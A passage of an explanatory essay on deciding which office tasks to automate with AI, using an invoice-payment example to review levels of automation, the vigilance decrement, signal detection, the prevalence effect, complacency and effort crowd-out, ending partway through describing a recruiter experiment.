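# Deciding which tasks to automate when human attention is limited

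## The decision and the human role that automation leaves

In system design, function allocation means deciding which parts of a job people do and which parts machines do. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the mid-twentieth century, first for aircraft and air traffic control, later for power plants and cars, and now for office work with AI. After a task is automated, someone usually still has to watch the machine, approve its output or handle what it cannot, and that person's attention is limited.

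An office that pays suppliers has to find the order for each invoice, compare the amounts, check that the bank account belongs to the supplier, decide whether to pay, and release the money. An AI system can do some or all of this, and the office can divide the work in four ways. Under manual work, clerks handle every invoice. With checked AI, the system prepares a decision on every invoice and a clerk reviews it before any money moves. With selective automation, the system settles some invoices alone, perhaps small repeat bills from known suppliers, and clerks decide the rest. With unchecked AI, the system settles every invoice and nobody reviews the result before it takes effect.

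Unchecked AI is the same as full automation. Partial automation is any arrangement in which AI does part of a task and a person keeps a role in it, so it includes both checked AI and selective automation.

Partial automation may last even as AI improves. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm often spends least by buying a fairly accurate system and keeping people for the remainder. For tasks that computer vision could take on in the United States, the paper estimates that single firms could profitably automate work worth about 11% of the pay attached to those tasks, mostly through partial automation. Its model measures the human share in working time. An office that keeps people in the process is also assuming that they will do the remainder as well as they once did the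 whole task, which working time doesn't show.

### Stages and levels of automation

Approving a payment takes several steps, so the payment office needs to ask whether AI should do each step, not just whether it should do the whole task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The office might have software fetch every invoice and order (gathering) and flag any supplier whose account number has changed (analysis), leave the choice to a clerk, and have the bank's system send the money automatically.

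Aviation has long mixed the degrees in this way, and Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, collects examples. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the aircraft's sensors may detect it at once, while the fire bell stays silent until the plane has climbed to, for example, 400 feet. The automation both detects the fire and determines when the pilots are told. Aviation has been more cautious about automating actions, though human involvement can be worth keeping at one stage but lead to deaths at the next. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, even though its pilots had responded immediately to an automatic warning of high ground. They had earlier extended the speed brake, which slows the aircraft, and did not retract it. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash.

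The usual measure of the degree of automation is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. They devised it for the remote control of undersea vehicles, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools). The table follows the simplified version that Inagaki prints and adds a payment-office equivalent for each level.

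| Level | What the computer does | With one invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk does everything |
| 2 | Offers every possible action | Lists pay, part-pay, query, hold and refuse |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Lists pay and hold |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Suggests pay |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Pays once the clerk clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Pays at five o'clock unless a clerk objects |
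| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pays and sends the clerk a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Pays; the clerk can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it so decides | Pays; reports only the payments it selects |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Pays and reports nothing |

Checked AI sits at level 5, and levels 7 to 10 are all unchecked AI. Level 6 appears to include a check but may not provide one when the clerk is busy. If the clerk is absent, payments stop at level 5, but at level 6 they continue and any invoice that nobody opened is paid unchecked. Selective automation has no single place on the scale, since the office handles some invoices at level 7 or above and others at level 5 or below.

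*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the role its user plays. An operator directs everything the agent does, and a collaborator plans and works alongside it. A consultant supplies preferences and expertise while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs a password, gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The word "approver" can mislead, because this user has a much lighter job than a clerk who reviews every payment. The role is closer to selective automation, since most decisions go through without anyone seeing them.

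Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-bounded job. The payment office would therefore still have to choose among the four options even if it bought a better model.

### The older method: what people and machines each do better

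Designers compared the abilities of people and machines before anyone divided tasks into stages. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) drew up a list of eleven abilities that became known as the Fitts list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts, who edited the report. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding fast and with smooth force, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list assigns each function to whichever side does it better.

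Parts of Fitts and colleagues' list of human strengths are now out of date, and they warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. The example agent that Feng and colleagues describe forms research questions from what it has read and changes its plan when it meets an obstacle, which involves improvisation and a fair amount of reasoning from cases.

Even with updated entries, the method would have other problems. Inagaki cites Sheridan's complaint that using the list requires data about the particular situation, which mostly do not exist. He adds that a person who outperforms the machine in the morning may not do so after a long shift, so a designer has to ask who does what and when. Airline pilots, for example, usually steer and manage the climb themselves at take-off, often hand both tasks to the automation in cruise, and may take one back for the descent.

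A deeper objection concerns the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, quote the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argues that using a computer's strength does not replace a human weakness but creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. They still defend the list because, in their view, it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers automate a function when the machine performs it better. They treat the list as a theory that explains such decisions, not as a guide for making them. This is a reasonable defence of the list as science, but it gives little help to an office manager who has to decide what to automate.

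For that manager, a more useful part of the 1951 report comes a few pages before the list, where Fitts and colleagues set out four futures for the air traffic controller: no human role, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control with people performing the critical functions, and human control with better displays and computers. They called the monitor's job "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping a person alert. Someone who must step in during an emergency needs to know what the traffic was doing just beforehand, and long inactivity makes people lose track. They advised giving people active work and having machines monitor the people. They pointed out that the railways had long done this, leaving men to keep the trains moving and relying mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions.

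Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected readers to dispute the claim that people are such poor monitors, and noted in the foreword that experiments could settle it. This claim bears more directly on AI today than anything else in the chapter, because a better model does not make the person watching it more alert.

### The jobs that remain and the attention they need

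Automation leaves people four kinds of job. When a system pays invoices, for example, a clerk may monitor the payments as they go out and step in if something looks wrong, or read and approve each proposed payment before it takes effect. A clerk may also take over the work by hand after the system has failed, perhaps in the middle of a batch, or decide the leftover invoices that the system passes on because it cannot settle them.

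A person has to approve the output of checked AI and decide the cases that selective automation leaves over. Even with unchecked AI, someone is still answerable for the payments and has to cope when the system stops. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites experimental evidence that operators cannot simply forget a fully automated task, because it becomes an extra monitoring task on top of their other work.

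These jobs run into different limits on attention, one of which is how long a person can sustain it. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research, describes vigilance as keeping one's focus for a long period while few events call for a response. Monitoring fits this description fully, and people tend to miss more the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement). Approving fits it less closely, because the clerk acts on every invoice. But if one invoice in a hundred is wrong, the clerk is right to click "approve" ninety-nine times for every time they should click "reject", and may keep approving without paying attention.

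People are also limited in how well they can divide their attention, which *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes as managing mental resources across several stimuli or goals. This limit affects anyone who monitors or approves while doing other work, which is normal because freeing the clerk for other work was often the reason to automate. People seem able to perform some mental operations, such as choosing a response, only one at a time. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* reports that in laboratory tasks as simple as pressing a button at a signal, making one response can delay the next by half a second or more. At 30 miles an hour, half a second adds about seven metres to a car's braking distance. The same delay is negligible in a payment office, but tasks still queue there. While the clerk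 is thinking about a supplier's complaint, the judgement on the invoice waits, or the clerk skips it.

People also respond more slowly after switching from one task to another, even when the two never overlap. *The temporal dynamics of task processing and choice in a novel multitasking paradigm* attributes this to interference from the old goal and the effort of retrieving the new one. Taking over depends on switching more than any other job does. Fitts and colleagues cite a flight experiment in which pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented suddenly saw their instruments and had to level the aircraft. They took an average of 1.55 seconds just to begin moving the controls. Handling leftover cases requires the same kind of switch on a smaller scale, many times a day, and the clerk lacks the background they would have picked up by handling each file from the beginning.

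It is unclear how far these findings transfer to office work. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors* with office processes in mind, and notes that the field mostly studies physical control tasks, often in emergencies. A payment clerk can usually stop and think, so a delay of a second or two matters far less than it does in a cockpit. But the review also reports that people resume control more slowly when they are multitasking, and that a perceived lack of time pressure may lengthen the handover. In an office, a slow takeover probably means a clerk spending the morning working out which payments in a batch the system had already made.

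### Counting faults, catches and false alarms

To compare the four options, the office needs to count the AI's errors and the clerk's responses to them. Suppose the AI marks 1,000 payments as ready to go, but 10 should not go because of problems such as a duplicate invoice, a wrong amount or a fraudster's account number. A clerk reviews all 1,000. The clerk's results in this example are invented.

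| | Clerk rejects | Clerk approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty payments | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Correct payments | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

The fault rate, *e*, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong or harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of these faults that the checker catches, here 7 in 10, or 70%. A false alarm is a correct output that the checker rejects. There are 20 false alarms, about 2% of the correct payments.

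Judging the clerk takes both kinds of count, because overall accuracy is misleading. This clerk makes the right call on 977 of 1,000 payments, but a clerk who approved every payment without reading it would be right on 990 and stop no faults.

The table also shows that the clerk reads 1,000 payments to stop seven faults, or about 143 readings for each fault stopped. If the detection rate drops to 30%, the office pays for the same 1,000 readings but stops only three faults, or about 333 readings for each. False alarms also delay payments to suppliers who did nothing wrong. A check can also make the result worse. Feng and colleagues note that when the material is too complex for users to follow, their involvement may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone.

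An office can easily misjudge *d* because it has a record of the seven rejected faults but can't tell the three missed ones from the 970 good payments until a supplier or an auditor complains. The same clerk's *d* also varies with how often faults turn up, how long the session lasts and what else the clerk has to do. The choice among the four options therefore depends on when the benefits of a human role outweigh its drawbacks, given how people actually pay attention.

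## Why people miss rare faults during long monitoring

Psychologists first studied how the length of a session affects detection because British radar operators in the Second World War were missing German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review on tank crews, the operators had extensive training and every reason to try hard, yet they missed more submarines as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

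### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth's participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white face, one step each second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to press a key within eight seconds. *Vigilance Overload Measured by Computerized Mackworth Clock Test* (Ustun, Ozer and colleagues, 2019) describes twelve double jumps per half-hour, 45 seconds to five minutes apart, with none in the last ten minutes. Fewer than 1% of the pointer's movements were therefore double jumps, close to the 1% fault rate in the payment office.

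Mackworth published the results in 1948. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then more gradually for the rest of a two-hour session. Shalev describes Mackworth's variations on the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered completely. Some people had to wait for a telephone message while watching the clock, which made them worse overall. But their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour and told them to try harder. Another group was told to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this warning had no effect.

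The telephone result could mean that encouragement works or that any interruption does. Klein and Feltmate (2025) credit the interruption in *The vigilance decrement*, their review of 75 years of research, because Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive did not help. Telling people how well they were doing did help.

Many later experiments found the same downward curve, but the size of the decline is harder to establish. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal was stationary, the loss in detection was small and practically complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals such as Mackworth's pointer produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He also complained that few studies had properly measured how well people detected the signal when they were fresh, and that averaging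 results over 10 to 30 minutes hid the steepest part of the curve.

### Poor discrimination, a high threshold or a lapse

A clerk who misses a faulty invoice may have noticed nothing odd, or may have felt a slight doubt and let it through. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two kinds of miss. It assumes that each invoice arouses some degree of suspicion and that the clerk rejects it if that suspicion exceeds a threshold. Faulty invoices arouse more suspicion on average, but the groups overlap because an honest supplier may have changed banks and a good forgery looks ordinary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies this theory to people monitoring AI and adds that the cues to a fault must be accessible and arrive in time. More attention doesn't help if good and bad payments look the same on the screen.

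Sensitivity, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the gap between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. It is different from the detection rate *d*. The clerk in the earlier example caught 7 of 10 faults and raised 20 false alarms on 990 correct payments. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, those counts give a *d*′ of about 2.57 and a threshold 2.05 standard deviations above the average for correct payments.

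Suppose the same clerk catches only 53% of faults by late afternoon. At least three changes could cause this, and each would lead to a different number of false alarms.

| Change since the morning | Faults caught | False alarms on 990 correct payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20 |
| Faults became harder to tell apart from good payments (*d*′ fell to 2.12) | 53% | 20 |
| The clerk needs more suspicion before rejecting (threshold rose to 2.5) | 53% | 6 |
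| The clerk approves a quarter of the invoices unread | 53% | 15 |

Much vigilance research has relied on detection rates alone, and *Beyond detection rate* argues that these conceal shifts in people's threshold for reporting a signal. Researchers who also counted false alarms have disagreed since 1963 about whether detections fall because this threshold rises or because people lose sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute. By the late 1970s, most experiments pointed to a rising threshold. Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A meta-analysis of 42 studies then found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks.

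Many of the apparent losses of sensitivity may be errors of measurement. People in vigilance experiments raise few false alarms, so when their threshold for reporting a target rises, false alarms can barely decrease. Only detections fall noticeably, and the calculation shows a loss of sensitivity that did not happen. One experiment tested this by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals. For some participants, the researchers included the names of other animals as lures, which drew more false alarms. When they compared only the targets with the lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the rise in the threshold remained. In another large data set, a new analysis attributed an apparent loss of sensitivity to lapses, periods when people did not respond to the task at all. Klein and Feltmate still think it is unwarranted to dismiss sensitivity loss in every case.

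For a clerk checking invoices, the larger dangers seem to be lapses of attention and a rising threshold for reporting a fault. Invoices arrive more slowly than the items in laboratory tests, and the clerk can put the order beside the invoice instead of remembering it.

### The best threshold at different fault rates

A rising threshold may be a sensible response to rare faults. Rejecting a payment risks the cost of a false alarm, and approving it risks the cost of a missed fault. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the clerk should reject when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty payment as from a correct one, where

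β = ((1 − *e*) / *e*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fault)

and both costs are measured against making the right decision. If the two mistakes cost the same, β is 9 at a fault rate of 10% and 999 at 0.1%. Usually a missed fault costs more. The table assumes that it costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, and that the clerk keeps the morning's *d*′ of 2.57.

| Fault rate | β | Detection rate | Correct payments rejected | Payments read per fault caught |
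|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 94% | 16% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 41% | 0.25% | about 2,500 |

When faults become rarer, this clerk goes from catching nearly all of them to missing most, even without tiring or daydreaming. A manager could require the clerk to catch 94% of faults at the lower rate too, but the office would then delay about 175 good payments for each fault caught.

People lower their threshold for reporting a fault when faults are more common. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. A larger disc appeared in 2% to 36% of rows. When it appeared more often, participants made more correct detections but also more false alarms, as a lower threshold would produce.

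A good part of the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during long monitoring, may come from people learning how rare signals really are. Practice sessions usually contain far more signals than the test itself, so people begin by expecting too many and then correct themselves. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. The same explanation would apply to an office with a new AI system, where clerks start out suspicious and then learn that nearly everything is fine.

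People's expectations of failure may change within minutes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign of failure. When the defect came right after a visibly failed task, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correctly completed task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These counts are small, and the paper describes the effect as suggestive. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and seeing the previous round's outcome did not correct that confidence.

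### Why attention drifts

Psychologists have several rival explanations for why a clerk stops reading and why half an hour's rest restored the performance of Mackworth's participants. Learning the fault rate can't explain either.

The predominant explanation for missed faults, according to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, is resource depletion. In this account, monitoring is hard mental work that draws on a limited pool of resources, and a continuous task leaves no time to refill it. Underload theories instead hold that monitoring is too dull to hold people's attention. In the mindlessness version, people slip into automatic responding. In the mind-wandering version, as *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* explains, their attention moves to thoughts unrelated to the task. An opportunity-cost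 account holds that people weigh monitoring against other uses of their attention. The longer a clerk checks invoices without finding an error, the less worthwhile it seems to check another rather than answer a message or plan the evening.

The accounts lead to different expectations about what would help.

| Account | Breaks | Pay | A harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Rest restores detection | Helps little once resources are low | Speeds the decline |
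| Underload and mind-wandering | Any change of activity helps | Helps by renewing interest | Slows the decline if the task becomes more absorbing |
| Opportunity cost | Help if people can do what they were putting off | Helps by making watching worth more | Speeds the decline unless the extra effort pays |

Every account can explain why breaks help, but the benefit of short breaks seems harder to explain by depletion. In one study that Klein and Feltmate cite, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline, though 30 seconds seems a short time to restore a depleted mental resource. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that expecting a monetary reward can also reduce the decline, which fits depletion less well than the other two accounts. The best evidence for depletion comes from task difficulty. In experiments summarised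 in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, performance fell further over time when people also had to hold information in memory.

Feedback also reduces the decline, though Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) found in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* that the benefit depended on a person's cognitive ability. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the results, and expect several causes to operate at once. They note that even jumping spiders respond less as a task goes on, and that caffeine reduces the drop. Boredom with office work is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

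### Rare targets that stay in view

Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, while an invoice stays on the screen until the clerk has finished with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast for X-rays. Screening mammography finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and the radiologist can study each image before moving on. Even with time to look, people are more likely to miss something when it is rare.

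In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated baggage X-rays. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the proportion of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target dropped from 50% to 1%. This is called the prevalence effect, and it also appears in simple searches, such as finding a letter T among Ls. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people missed 40% or more of targets in several experiments where 10% of displays or fewer contained one.

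The same paper gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those searches are difficult and their targets are rare, so the figures can't show how much rarity contributes. Experiments that vary how often targets appear are better evidence. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites work that found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport security officers. Drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when they become rare.

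People miss rare targets partly because their threshold for reporting one rises. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. This also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold would. Payoffs have some influence too, as the formula implies. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, but prevalence still affected them more than reward did.

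People may also answer "nothing there" out of habit, before they have finished looking. Other misses happen because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most of the misses at low prevalence to wandering attention. A clerk who is thinking about something else may approve even a glaring fault, which a clerk with a slightly high threshold for flagging faults would still stop.

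For automation, this means that a more reliable AI can make its checker worse at catching faults. The number of faults a check stops is the number of outputs times the fault rate *e* times the detection rate *d*, and both rates can fall together. In the worked example, the clerk stops about 94 faults per 1,000 payments when the fault rate is 10%, and about 0.4 when it is 0.1%. The fault rate falls by a factor of 100 and the number of faults stopped falls by a factor of about 230, but the clerk still has to read all 1,000 payments.

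When the AI's fault rate falls a hundredfold, the rate of faulty payments that get past the clerk falls only about ninefold, from about 5.5 per 1,000 to 0.6. Real figures will depend on costs and on the clerk, and they could be worse if the faults that remain in a better system are subtler, which would also reduce *d*′. Programmers who approve an AI agent's permission prompts one after another face the same difficulty. Planting known faults among the real ones is an attempt to counter it.

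### Whether real jobs show the same decline

Laboratory vigilance tasks offer less variety and practice than many jobs do. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by J. A. Adams and colleagues in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, and detection declined little or not at all. Other researchers got similar results by making the task more mentally demanding, but the decline returned when the task became too demanding. Performance also held steady through the session when people had practised for several hundred trials, until detection was automatic.

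The objection applies especially to office work, because an invoice stays in view. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the evidence in 1971 and concluded that detections do not decline over a session when signals remain in view. The small losses Teichner reported for stationary signals are consistent with this conclusion.

Research on the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during long monitoring, began with trained operators failing at a real job. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* cites studies that report the decrement in air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security-camera monitoring and baggage screening. The decrement persisted even when people could confirm or correct their responses. It can also occur with complex displays. In one experiment, people had to watch three displays at once, and detection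 began to fall from the first signal.

The objection is therefore strongest for a clerk who approves invoices at a steady pace and weakest for someone monitoring a continuous flow of payments. It also applies only to the decline in detection over a session. The prevalence effect appears even among trained professionals and with images that stay in view, so a clerk could miss most rare faults from the first hour. Adams's participants missed many signals even though their performance barely declined, so an office that finds the same detection rate at nine o'clock and at noon still has to check whether that rate is high enough.

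## Why people check less when the AI is usually right

Faults can get through because a clerk misses them while reading an invoice, or because the clerk has stopped reading, often after weeks in which the AI made hardly any mistakes. Stopping may be careless, or it may be a reasonable use of a busy person's time, and the office should respond differently in each case.

### Complacency and automation bias

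Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its fault rate and the stakes warrant. For example, if an AI pays invoices by itself and a screen lists each payment as it goes out, a clerk who answers email all morning without looking at the screen may be complacent. Automation bias means following a machine's advice instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. A clerk shows it by reading an invoice the AI has marked "pay" and approving it without comparing the account number with the supplier's file.

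Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice, for example by rejecting a genuine invoice that the AI flagged as fraud.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately, and traced both to where people direct their attention. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The clerk attends to the emails because they need answers and the payments seem to need nothing. Automation bias depends on similar processes. The clerk would attend to the AI's recommendation rather than to the order and the account number, which could contradict it.

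Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams. An office that responds to a missed fault by telling clerks to be careful, or by adding a second reader, may therefore gain less than it expects.

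### Steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a computer flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. The share it caught stayed high or stayed low for some people, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

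After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and changes in reliability made no difference.

Complacency disappeared when people had no other tasks, which is good evidence for the attention account. This result also distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement, which can occur when watching is a person's only job.

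The group with constant reliability included people whose automation was constantly poor, so comparing it with the group whose automation changed in reliability does not show that good automation makes people inattentive. One explanation for the result is that people estimate how much watching a machine needs and stop revising that estimate if nothing disturbs it. An AI that gets one invoice in twenty wrong, month after month, could then produce complacency much as a more accurate one would.

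### How often a sensible person would check

The participants who missed failures also had to steer an aircraft. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in safety investigations, quotes their objection.

A person with several things to watch has to divide their attention among them. A source that seldom goes wrong needs only occasional checks, and even someone who checks it at the best possible rate will miss some faults that occur between checks. Missed faults alone therefore do not prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to state how often the person should have checked and then show that they checked less often.

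A simple model gives such a standard for the payment office. Each look at the outgoing payments costs the clerk *c* minutes of other work. Faults begin at a rate of λ per hour, and each costs *h* minutes of work for every hour it continues unnoticed. If the clerk looks every *T* hours, a fault runs for *T*/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is

*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*).

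Suppose a check takes five minutes, each fault wastes 60 minutes of work per hour until it is noticed, and one fault begins every ten working hours. The clerk should then check about every 77 minutes. If faults become a hundred times rarer, the best interval grows tenfold, to about 13 working hours, and the average fault runs for six and a half hours before anyone notices, up from 39 minutes. An auditor who finds such a fault may well call the clerk complacent. That criticism would be fair if the clerk checked only once a week, but not if they checked every 13 working hours, as they should.

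*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated an optimum of this kind for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when it should have become less efficient if growing trust had been making them complacent.

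In that model, the best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which conflicts with the square-root rule above. The optimum evidently depends heavily on the costs and the task that a researcher assumes. An accusation of complacency is therefore only as sound as the cost estimates behind it. An office that wants to hold clerks to a standard would do better to set the checking rate in advance than to judge it after a loss.

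### Effort as a choice

The sampling argument depends on the clerk and the office wanting the same thing. Usually a missed fault harms the office more than the clerk, but the clerk does most of the checking. In economic models of this situation, a worker weighs the effort of checking against the chance that it will change the decision, multiplied by the change's value to the worker. Reading an invoice that the AI got right changes nothing, so the value of reading falls as the AI improves.

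Suppose a clerk who spends one minute reading an invoice carefully catches 90% of faults. Each missed fault creates the equivalent of 30 minutes of work for the clerk, in complaints and explanations. At a fault rate of *e*, reading an invoice saves the clerk *e* × 0.9 × 30 minutes on average, so the clerk reads only if this exceeds one minute. The example leaves out false alarms.

| Fault rate | Value to the clerk of reading one invoice | Does the clerk read? | Faulty payments sent per 1,000 |
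|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 minutes | Yes | 10 |
| 4% | 1.1 minutes | Yes | 4 |
| 2% | 0.5 minutes | No | 20 |
| 1% | 0.3 minutes | No | 10 |
| 0.3% | 0.1 minutes | No | 3 |

The clerk stops reading when the fault rate falls below about 3.7%. If a system that is wrong 4% of the time is replaced with one that is wrong 2% of the time, the AI makes half as many mistakes, but five times as many faulty payments go out because the clerk no longer checks them. The new system would have to be wrong less than 0.4% of the time to let fewer faulty payments through than the old one did.

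The same comparison works for partial losses of effort. If the fault rate changes from *e*₁ to *e*₂ and the detection rate from *d*₁ to *d*₂, fewer faults get through only when

*e*₂(1 − *d*₂) < *e*₁(1 − *d*₁).

If a clerk who caught 90% of faults stops checking altogether, fewer faults will get through only if the new AI's fault rate is less than a tenth of the old one's. If the clerk caught half, the new rate has to be less than half the old one. Effort crowd-out, the fall in a person's effort caused by good machine advice, therefore does the most damage where people used to check well. Real clerks are unlikely to stop all at once, because some invoices look riskier than others, so the damage would probably appear more gradually than in the table.

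Some of the unread invoices are not worth checking, even for the office. If a missed fault creates 300 minutes of work for the office, a careful reading saves more time than it takes, on average, when the fault rate is above about 0.37%. Between 0.37% and 3.7%, the clerk skips checks that the office would want. Below 0.37%, skipping the checks is better for both the clerk and the office.

Dell’Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives a more general version in which effort varies from case to case. A recruiter has to decide whether a job candidate is good enough to interview. The recruiter uses an AI's score to work out the probability *P* that the candidate is good. If the recruiter follows the score, the chance of being right is the larger of *P* and 1 − *P*. The recruiter can instead investigate and learn the truth, which takes effort *C*, measured on a scale where being right is worth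 1. Investigating is therefore worthwhile only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise AI gives probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so fewer candidates are worth investigating.

For example, assume that half the candidates are good and that *C* is 0.2. Let *s* be a candidate's score, from 0 to 1, and *a* the AI's precision. In Dell'Acqua's model, scores for good candidates have density *as*^(*a*−1), and scores for the others have density *a*(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1). These assumptions give the following results.

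| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter investigates | Accuracy of recruiter and AI together | Recruiter's payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 85% | 32% | 95.9% | 0.90 |
| 95% | 9% | 98.2% | 0.96 |

As the AI improves, joint accuracy falls and then recovers. The recruiter's payoff rises throughout, because each improvement saves the recruiter enough effort to outweigh any added mistakes. The drop in accuracy hurts an employer who cares about mistakes but doesn't put in the effort.

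The model assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort to investigate always finds the truth, which overstates how accurate recruiters are. In the model, underrating the AI can therefore never lead to worse decisions, since it only makes the recruiter investigate more often. But if people who investigate are still wrong more often than the AI, distrusting it can make their decisions worse.

### The recruiter experiment

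Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, hired through an online freelance platform at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested adults' numeracy, so every decision had a known right answer. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

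Dell’Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to work without AI, with an AI that was right about 75% or about 85% of the time, or with a "perfect" AI that supplied the true answers. The instructions stated how accurate the recruiter's AI was. Recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback. After excluding 19 people who failed an attention check, Dell’Acqua analysed 5,184 decisions.

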